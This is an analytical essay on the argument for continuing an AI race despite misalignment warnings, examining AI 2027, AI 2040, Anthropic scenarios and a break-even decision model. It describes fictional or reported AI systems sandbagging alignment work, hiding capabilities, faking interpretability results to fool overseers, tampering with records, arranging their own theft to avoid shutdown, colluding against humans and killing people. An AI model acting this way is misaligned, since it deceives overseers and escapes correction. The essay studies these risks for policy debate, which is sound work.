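# The Argument for Continuing an AI Race After Warning Signs Because a Rival Is Months Behind

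## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

The rival-lag argument is the claim that an AI developer should continue developing its system despite signs that the system is misaligned, because a pause would let a close rival take the lead. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended. The argument appears in published scenarios of advanced AI, essays by company heads and the American debate over whether to slow AI down, usually with China as the rival.

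*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story, describes a company facing this decision. Researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, argue in a memo that its best system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model until further tests show what is going on. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is two months behind. If OpenBrain alone paused, China might take the lead and with it control over the future.

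By 2026, real companies and governments faced a similar choice. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that in July unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

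### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The evidence that the system is misaligned is inconclusive.
2. The rival is close behind.
3. A pause would cost the leader about as much lead as the pause lasts.
4. The rival would not pause.
5. Losing the lead would be lasting and very harmful.

So the developer should continue, perhaps with extra safeguards.

Speakers tend to state only the premises they need. Bessent's remark contains the fourth premise, and he went on to state the fifth, that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, stated the second and hinted at the third. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really ..."

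### What kind of claim each premise is

The premise that the evidence is inconclusive is partly a factual claim. A *warning sign* is evidence, usually short of proof, that a system is misaligned or that people cannot reliably control it. OpenBrain has several such signs about Agent-4. Copies of the model do better on some alignment tasks when monitors add random noise to them, as though they had been quietly sabotaging those tasks. Probes of the model's internal activity keep flagging topics such as deception and takeover. The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that they stay misaligned through training while appearing aligned. The company's methods could therefore miss a scheming system, but this does not show that Agent-4 is one. Sceptics inside the company answer that probes give false positives, and that monitoring would contain Agent-4 even if it were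 misaligned.

An engineer can measure how often a probe gives a wrong result, but deciding how much evidence is enough to stop requires a judgment about who bears the burden of proof. OpenBrain made that judgment months before the memo, reasoning that its techniques seemed to work well enough in practice, so the doubters had to prove their case. A company that put the burden on those who wanted to continue could stop on the same probe results.

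Misalignment can be fairly mundane. Agent-3, the older model, is misaligned because it flatters its users and covers up failed work, but OpenBrain can still retrain it or switch it off. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against them. Axios reported an example from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

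The rival's closeness is the most measurable of the five premises, once it is clear whether the measure is based on public releases or internal capability. A *lag* is the time a trailing developer needs to match what the leader can do now, and the leader's *lead* is the same interval. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures appear in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, dates models by release and finds Chinese ones about seven months behind on average. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's writer adds a personal estimate of two more months. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's two-month lag is measured against OpenBrain's internal capability, since OpenBrain has never released Agent-4.

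A lag given in months can also understate how far apart two systems are. *AI 2027* uses an *R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the scenario, Agent-4 raises OpenBrain's multiplier to about 50, or roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. At that rate two months would bring eight or nine years of progress, though *AI 2027* expects diminishing returns to set in well before then. The process behind such numbers is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that this was "starting to happen" across the industry.

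Even an exact figure for the lag would not settle whether the rival counts as close, because deciding how large a lead is enough requires a judgment about risk. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would have to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training, internal use or release. Any estimate of how far a pause would set back the leader is a forecast, and it depends on which activity stops. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks for a pause in the use of one model. *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, includes the much broader option of temporarily halting all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce this by making companies use all their computing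 power to serve outside customers. Holding back a finished model for safety tests pauses only its release, and the developer can keep advancing its capabilities internally.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. In Amodei's usage, training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that developers may automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Usage is not settled, as the AI Futures Project also counts a temporary pause as pacing, and Fist and Khan call the word vague.

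The third premise rests on arithmetic. If the leader is *L* months ahead and pauses all capability work for *d* months while the rival keeps its speed, the lead afterwards is *L* − *d* months. With a two-month lead, a one-month pause leaves the leader one month ahead and a three-month pause leaves it one month behind. Amodei makes the same point in a passage that Qian quotes, saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

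A more general form is *L* − *c*·*d*, where *c* is the share of each paused month that the leader actually loses. Under the premise, *c* is close to one. It would be lower if part of the rival's speed came from following the leader. ChinaTalk calls such gains *drafting*, a term from cycling, whether they come through copied outputs, published ideas, cheaper data or theft. One form of drafting is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as when a Chinese laboratory trains its coding model on answers from an American one. If the leader stops producing new models, the follower soon has less to copy, but nobody has yet observed a leading developer stop for long enough to measure how much less.

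The premise that the rival would not pause is a forecast of what it would do if the leader stopped, and its behaviour during a race does not settle that. Direct evidence consists mostly of statements. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". Gao is an adviser, and he was responding to a call to slow down when no American pause was on offer. Distrust also affects the forecast. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who saw the American advocates of slowing and their opponents as sharing the aim of containing China.

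What this premise has to show depends on whether the proposed pause is unilateral or coordinated. A *unilateral* pause, as OpenBrain's would be, is the act of one developer or state alone. Rivals make a *coordinated* pause together under an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and even the campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. The objection that China would carry on alone does not answer such a proposal. An objector has to argue that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, or that the deal would break down later. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* considers and rejects a version of the last objection, that a pause would not hold because each country is too afraid of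 falling behind the other.

The fifth premise combines a forecast that a lost lead would stay lost with a value judgment that the loss would be very harmful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Biden-era efforts to restrict China's access to chips partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The value judgment depends on who wins and what one thinks of them. In its scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic explicitly states that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

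People who hold that value draw different conclusions from it. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, agree that a world where Beijing dominated AI would be more censored, more closely watched and hostile to human rights, but they object to American companies using that prospect to escape democratic oversight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but argues for slowing down in the same essay.

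The five premises also don't establish the conclusion on their own. Someone still has to compare the danger of losing the lead with the danger of losing control of the system, which requires estimating how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Bessent makes that comparison simply by saying "nothing else matters."

### Variants of the argument

The rival may be a domestic company. The fictional company OpenBrain is racing both China and American competitors that its creators imagine are three to nine months behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

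The fourth and fifth premises change when the rival is domestic. One government can order both companies to stop, so whether the rival would pause depends partly on the law. Amodei's plan includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, though he warns that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. The harm also differs, because the winner would be another firm under the same laws. A company might fear for its revenue, and it might also think that its lead does some good. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices more strongly than a follower can, but he adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

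"Continue" can also mean either carrying on unchanged or carrying on with fixes. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes the second when he suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. This sounds more cautious, but it also assumes that the fixes work on a system that may be hiding its aims. A developer could go further than the chief executive's plan without halting all research. For example, the AI Futures Project recommends that a developer withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself, and wait for good safeguards.

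The remaining distinction is between what decision-makers should do and what they will do. Bessent and Sacks argue that the US should not slow down. *AI 2027* predicts what decision-makers will do. It says that its scenario is not a recommendation and that its goal is accuracy. It also says that, of the two choices it gives OpenBrain, slowing down is better than racing. A reader can therefore find its story of the race entirely believable and still agree that racing is a bad choice.

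AI Impacts, a research group, makes the related point that people in any race may be racing without being in a situation that rewards it, and that this matters when the race endangers others. In its example, a man says he must risk your family's lives to win an enormously important chess championship, and you would first want to know whether the championship exists.

So the two claims need different evidence. Justifying the decision to continue requires showing that the premises are true and that continuing is less dangerous than stopping. Predicting that decision requires knowing what executives and officials believe, what they stand to lose, and how people in their position have behaved before. They can act on a false premise as readily as on a true one. Qian thinks something like this is already happening in Washington, where the fear that China is catching up persists even though Chinese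 models keep ranking behind American ones in evaluations.

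## How AI scenarios write the decision to continue

### August to October 2027

*AI 2027* builds up to OpenBrain's decision over three months. By August 2027, AI systems do most of the research on their own successors, and American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. In February, China stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2. China's last spy at OpenBrain has since passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI speeds up algorithmic research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. DeepCent has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%.

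On these figures, OpenBrain is in a stronger position than "two months behind" suggests. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, and new American restrictions on chip exports make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. If DeepCent now has what OpenBrain had in June, it would need about four months at that pace, not two, to reach OpenBrain's August level. The people who later argue for continuing treat two months as all the time OpenBrain has.

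The White House prepares several options that August. The government could take datacentres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. Diplomats consider a treaty under which the United States and China might halt research if there were evidence of an AI going rogue, but Washington would rather extend its lead. China fears that it is losing and raises the idea of arms control, but nothing comes of it.

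The warning signs appear in September. Adding noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks but not on most of its other work, which suggests that it was holding back on alignment research in particular. Probes flag takeover and deception even in copies working on unrelated tasks, although OpenBrain cannot rule out that every flag is false. Any single anomaly could be normal for AI work, so the safety team bases its memo on the pattern. By then Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity.

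In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still two months behind. They think a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government could either sabotage the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiate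 a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

That list of alternatives omits a plan the government has had since August to more than double OpenBrain's computing power by taking capacity from its American competitors. This would protect the lead without a bombing or a treaty. The treaty also looks less far-fetched than the executives suggest, since China has already sought arms control and has just joined a public call for a pause. China could be insincere, because a trailing country gains from stopping the leader whether or not it intends to pause too, but the committee could test that only by negotiating.

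### The race ending

*AI 2027* gives this meeting two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, but it only edits the document that sets out how the model should behave and does a little retraining. The warning signs go away, and leadership is easily persuaded that the danger is gone too. Agent-4 is still misaligned but more careful, and it starts designing a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

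By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The wider gap should make a pause less risky for the US, and China now badly wants one. Its leader understands that advanced AI could help the US overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue.

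OpenBrain's reason for continuing changes within a month. In October it could not stop because DeepCent was close behind, but by November DeepCent is falling back, and this is treated as a reason that stopping is unnecessary. If a short lag and a growing one both count in favour of continuing, then the decision does not depend on the length of the lag. OpenBrain's leaders could reply that three months is still a thin margin and that the Chinese offer might be a trick, but they make neither point in the story.

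Continuing also makes the decision harder to reverse. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee is easy to persuade because it settled the question months ago, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. Someone who voted in October to continue and look again later would be reviewing evidence prepared by the system under suspicion.

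In the race ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain keeps going so that China will not control the future. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, secretly agree to support each other against the humans while urging both armies to rearm. They then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. In mid-2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and neither country controls the future.

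### The slowdown ending

In this ending, the committee members are under public pressure and fear misalignment themselves, and they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two of them vote differently in the other ending.

OpenBrain does less at first than the safety team wanted. It keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies coordinate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from previous weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and hid this so that it could align its successor to itself.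 OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence.

A partial slowdown turns circumstantial evidence into evidence that the leadership accepts. The executives who called the case inconclusive in October had treated the uncertainty as a reason to carry on, but the company could also reduce it by working on it for a few weeks.

OpenBrain's new model, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, which lets the team catch any plotting, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold that Agent-4 had reached. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have systems of similar capability. OpenBrain has lost its two-month lead in about two months, as expected under the rival-lag argument, even though American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent are slowing DeepCent by about a quarter.

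The President uses the plan from August to protect what remains of the lead. Under the Defense Production Act, he shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has 50% of the world's total, five times DeepCent's share. Human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the research on both sides. In January, Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By February, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

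OpenBrain therefore loses its lead by slowing down, but not the race. This undercuts the premise that a lost lead can't be regained, at least when the country that slows down has a large reserve of computing power that its rival lacks. The recovery also depends on some luck. The trailing companies' leaders cooperate instead of suing, in return for a place in the merged project. The researchers find a working alignment method within about three months. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, but holds back.

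DeepCent is behind in the race but reasons the same way. It knows what OpenBrain found in Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but it sees no way to slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership orders it to adopt a quick alignment method that everyone present thinks is likely to work, but the method fails.

The same argument comes up again at OpenBrain in April 2028, when the company has Safer-4, a *superintelligence*, or an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AIs themselves wrote most of the tests that suggest it is safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time and are told that DeepCent is too close behind. OpenBrain continues, and this time nothing goes wrong, because Safer-4 happens to be aligned. The company's leaders reason no better than the committee did in the race ending, but the earlier slowdown has given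 them a better system.

The authors wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then looked for the most likely path from the same starting point that would leave humans in control, and rewrote that branch several times. They prefer slowing down to racing but do not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. Even the hopeful ending leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in control of a superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

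### A close rival at home

A variation on *AI 2027*, written in early 2026 with help from the original team, makes OpenBrain's closest rivals American. Two other fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each a month behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. The variation also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government is somewhat more competent.

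In this scenario, a trailing company is the first to use the lag argument. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's logs show that the model had recognised the risk of overdose and told nobody. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4% to 9%. After more training, its next model seems better behaved, but staff cannot rule out that the misalignment has only become harder to see. NeuroMorph deploys the new model internally anyway because OpenBrain's lead is growing. Elaris has kept its models reasoning in readable text because opaque reasoning made bad behaviour harder to catch. As it falls further behind, it switches to opaque reasoning, but only after research that seems to make this safe.

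When the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. Officials see that shutting down either model could lose the race to China, but also that neither country would win with a misaligned AI. They order OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4 once they judge it more likely than not to be misaligned, a much lower standard of proof than OpenBrain's leaders apply in the original. Domestic competition makes this easier because the US can still fall back on Elaris's model, whereas in the original OpenBrain had only its own weaker systems.

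The decision comes too late to contain Agent-4, which foresaw a shutdown and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In November the US falls behind China for the first time. Washington merges US companies' computing power into Elaris and narrowly regains the lead by December. Meanwhile, Agent-4 has published its own weights, and more than a dozen governments are using it. The crisis ends in a treaty that at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and in a secret deal that gives the misaligned AIs three-quarters of outer space. In this plot, the US loses its lead because the suspect system had time to act before anyone stopped it, so the danger of pausing has little to do with how many months behind China was.

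### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. According to TIMEWELL, it appeared on 9 July 2026 and runs year by year from 2027 to 2040. In its main story, Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by a decade. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to make development take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Plan A does this through a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly. *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2027* who had a smaller part in the new scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

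Plan A does not dispute that a unilateral pause would use up the leader's margin. It proposes that the rival pause too, which lowers *c*, the share of each paused month that the leader loses. If both countries stop, *c* is zero and the leader keeps its whole margin, however small. Verification is important to the plan because the leader has to know *c*. A hidden Chinese datacentre would raise *c* without Washington noticing, and Beijing faces the same risk from a hidden American one.

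Plan B, which TIMEWELL summarises as "sabotage China", lowers *c* by force. The slowdown branch of *AI 2027* includes a version of this. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the defences they require are slowing China's progress by 40%, so a month's American pause would shorten the lead by a little over half a month. Sabotage can also fail. In the same story, the cyberattacks that the President orders after the theft of Agent-2 do no serious damage, because China has already cut its main datacentre off from outside connections. Stronger measures mean strikes on another nuclear power's territory. Plan B therefore swaps some of the risk of losing the lead for a risk of war, and it gives China no reason to develop its own systems more carefully.

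### Anthropic's two possible leads

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats China's lag as the result of policy. In its first scenario, the US tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation by Chinese laboratories, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In its second, the US leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. No one discovers a misaligned system in either scenario, so the scenarios don't include a decision about whether to continue with one.

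Anthropic describes how a close race could make a decision to continue go badly. Companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments could hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a longer lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and make it easier to engage China on safety. This accepts much of the rival-lag argument's picture of the world, but the remedy is to lengthen the lag before the warning signs come. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that remedy, since the policies would hold back its Chinese competitors.

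*AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that the remedy would be enough. In the scenario, China behaves roughly as Anthropic expects a trailing rival to behave, asking for arms control in August and offering large concessions in November. The Americans are the obstacle, because they lose interest in a deal as their position improves. A year's lead is certainly easier to use for safety than a two-month lead, and a government that had decided beforehand to use it that way would be much better off. But a longer lead doesn't ensure that it will be used for safety. In the race ending, OpenBrain's lead grows by a month, which makes its leaders bolder.

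Anthropic also expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. If so, falling behind for some months would be damaging but recoverable, which weakens the case for taking a risk with a suspect system. But elsewhere Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. A country with far more chips could then expect to recover from a pause, as OpenBrain does, while a country whose lead depends on anything else would risk more by pausing.

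The Centre for Future Generations builds five core scenarios, each with two possible endings, from two questions: whether automated research makes capabilities grow quickly or gradually, and whether one actor or several dominate development. A race between close competitors fits the scenarios with fast growth and several dominant actors, but the number of months between competitors is not one of the variables. Kokotajlo and his colleagues made that number central to their plot, which is partly why it is prominent in the debate.

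### Objections to the plots

The slowdown ending is the easier of the two to call unrealistic, because it was written to reach a hopeful outcome. The variation with three American companies started partly from one such doubt, that a system as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would not let OpenBrain shut it down without a fight. *AI 2027* responds to this objection in a note, which says that escaping seemed likely to do a misaligned AI more harm than good, because people would probably notice eventually. The note adds that this could be wrong and lists reasons why, including that race pressure might make the consequences of being caught mild. That possibility is also a problem for OpenBrain's leaders, because a company known to be in a hurry deters a misaligned system less.

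AI 2027 also concedes that the merger of the American companies is legally and politically possible only because their leaders agree to it. Without that agreement, OpenBrain would have entered 2028 level with DeepCent and with only twice its computing power.

The race ending is harder to accuse of working backwards from a chosen conclusion, because AI 2027 says it was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind. About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. Its weak point is that the warning signs must be strong enough to split the committee 6–4 but weak enough to vanish after some light retraining. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4. In that case OpenBrain would continue without facing the choice, and DeepCent's lag would play no part. If the evidence were stronger than in the story, the committee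 might well stop despite DeepCent.

Semafor reports that other critics, who want faster AI progress, have dismissed the "doomer" idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Neither *AI 2027* nor *AI 2040* depends on that claim, since both describe worlds in which humanity survives superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that enjoying the abundance means avoiding the risks. The critics' view still matters to the decision to continue, because if a misaligned system were unlikely to do much harm, OpenBrain's executives would be right to worry more about DeepCent.

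Plan A has drawn mostly political objections. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wrote that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, when most politicians treat them separately. The same reader thought it strange that no government in the plan takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that leaders would make a deal with Beijing only if they believed strongly in superintelligence, and that leaders who believed in it that strongly would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Another reader called the plan a wish-list in which the US makes only good decisions.

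With its subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of", the group partly concedes these readers' point, and its announcement claims only that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for. That is a reasonable standard for a proposal, but people who use the rival-lag argument are forecasting what China and the US will do. They can accept that a plan could work and still predict that nobody will try it.

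### What a story can establish

Lawfare, introducing another interview with Kokotajlo, uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. The method is good at finding gaps. To describe how a pause would hand the lead to China, for example, a writer has to specify who overtakes whom, with which computers, and what the government does in the meantime. Writing this out shows that the leader might recover by pooling its country's chips, and that a rival might ask for a treaty before anyone offers one, possibilities that are easy to miss when the argument is made in general terms.

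A coherent scenario can still be improbable, because each added event makes it more concrete but less likely. If a plot needs eight events, each with an 80% chance given those before it, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. The 6–4 votes put the two endings close together, perhaps deliberately, but they don't mean a real committee would have a 60% chance of continuing. *AI 2027* acknowledges that AI might develop up to five times more slowly than in its story. At a fifth of the speed, a two-month lag would represent far less research, and a committee would have much longer to investigate before anything irreversible happened.

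However, the improbability of one plot is only weak evidence against the broader prediction that a developer would continue after warning signs. A developer could do so without a leaked memo, an Oversight Committee or a Chinese rival exactly two months behind, and the total probability is the sum over all the ways it could happen. The scenarios describe a few of these in detail but don't establish how large the total is.

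## Weighing misalignment risk against the loss of a lead

OpenBrain's committee splits 6–4, but no one puts numbers on the disagreement. Some members may doubt that Agent-4 is misaligned. Others may think it probably is, but fear a Chinese lead more or expect to learn nothing from a few months of study. Treating the choice as a decision under uncertainty separates these disagreements. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named work.

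### What an unreliable alarm is worth

Suppose engineers think, before any testing, that a new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Their probe raises an alarm for 80% of misaligned systems, but also for 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 such systems, 20 are misaligned and the probe flags 16 of them. It also flags 24 of the 80 sound systems. Only 16 of the 40 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 40% chance of misalignment. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

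(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.40

Both sides at OpenBrain could cite this figure. The alarm is more likely false than true, as the sceptics suspect, but it has doubled the estimated risk of misalignment. In the variation on *AI 2027*, officials order a shutdown once they think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. By that standard they would leave this system running, but the standard doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

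A second alarm from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 64%, and a third to 83%. But two probes that both react to any text about deception are not independent, so the second would add very little. OpenBrain's safety team has stronger evidence than a run of similar alarms because, if Agent-4 is aligned, the results from adding noise and from the probes are unlikely to share a cause.

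If the probe raises no alarm, the chance of misalignment falls from 20% to about 7%. That result is much less reassuring if the system can recognise a test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra model could tell that it was being tested around half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe. If a misaligned system behaved well whenever it spotted a test, and spotted half of them, the probe's detection rate would drop from 80% to 40%. A clean result would then leave the chance of misalignment at 18%, and an alarm would raise it only to 25%.

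### The break-even condition

Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. If half of the misaligned systems at this level of capability would escape control, a 40% chance of misalignment means a 20% chance of losing control. The decision then depends on five quantities:

- *R* is the risk of loss of control if the leader continues.
- *R′* is the leader's risk if it pauses capability work and resumes later.
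- *r* is the chance that the pause hands the rival a lasting lead.
- *Q* is the rival's own risk of loss of control if it takes that lead.
- *h* is the harm done by a rival's AI that stays under the rival's control, as a share of the harm from loss of control.

Count loss of control as a harm of 1. If the leader continues, the expected harm is *R*. If it pauses, it has a 1 − *r* chance of keeping its lead and facing the lower risk *R′*. Otherwise the rival takes over, and either loses control, with a harm of 1, or keeps control, with a harm of *h*. The expected harm of pausing is therefore:

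(1 − *r*)*R′* + *r*(*Q* + (1 − *Q*)*h*)

Pausing is better when this is less than *R*, which rearranges to:

*r*(*Q* + (1 − *Q*)*h* − *R*) < (1 − *r*)(*R* − *R′*)

Whether to pause depends on how the extra harm from losing the lead, multiplied by the chance of losing it, compares with the safety gained by pausing, multiplied by the chance that the leader is still ahead to use it.

In one example, both countries are equally likely to lose control (*R* = *Q* = 0.20), and a pause cuts the leader's risk to *R′* = 0.08. If the leader has a 50% chance of losing its lead by pausing, pausing is better only when *h* is below 0.15. If the chance of losing the lead is 25%, that limit rises to 0.45. If it is 10%, pausing is better for every *h* up to 1.

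The value of *h* depends on what someone thinks a rival would do with a lasting lead. If loss of control kills almost everyone, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, *h* = 1 means that Chinese dominance is as bad as near-extinction. Bessent's "nothing else matters" requires an *h* not far below 1. Someone who expects censorship and surveillance, but thinks people would survive and perhaps recover their freedom, would choose a much lower value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the case for a moratorium, allows the harm from loss of control to exceed the whole benefit of winning, since it falls on both countries.

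The size of the original risk matters just as much. The table below shows the largest *h* at which pausing is still better. As in the example above, both sides are equally risky in every row, and the pause removes 60% of the leader's risk.

| *R* and *Q* | *R′* | Limit on *h* if *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.25 | If *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.45 | any up to 1 |
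| 0.75 | 0.30 | any up to 1 | any up to 1 | any up to 1 |

Informed people hold views across this whole range. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's preprint on the timing of AI safety research. The AI Futures Project uses 75% for a full-speed transition in a worked example. Two officials who agree entirely about China could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause because one puts the risk from misaligned AI at 5% and the other puts it much higher.

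The formula treats the leader's success as harmless, but even the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* concentrates power in a few hands, so *h* is better read as how much worse a rival's control would be than the leader's. The formula also omits the risk of war and the benefits that a pause delays. It assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the leader does, which models of races do not. And *r* and *R′* are not independent, because a longer pause usually lowers the leader's risk but makes the leader more likely to lose its lead.

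### A reckless rival

Many people who want to continue worry more about whether China could control a powerful AI than about what it would do with one. In the formula, this concern corresponds to a high *Q*. Raising *Q* from 0.20 to 0.50, with everything else unchanged, makes a pause by the leader alone much harder to justify. At *r* = 0.25, the limit on *h* drops from 0.45 to 0.12. At *r* = 0.5, pausing is worse even if the rival's controlled AI would do no harm at all. Pausing is still better for every *h* only when the chance of losing the lead is around one in ten.

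But a rival that loses control of its AI cannot use it to rule the world. The more careless someone thinks China is, the less weight they can give to Chinese dominance, which is why *h* is multiplied by 1 − *Q*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this reasoning to both countries. A state or company must stay in control of the most powerful AI systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but recursive self-improvement makes loss of control more likely. Recursive self-improvement may therefore produce no human winner, which undermines the reason for racing towards it.

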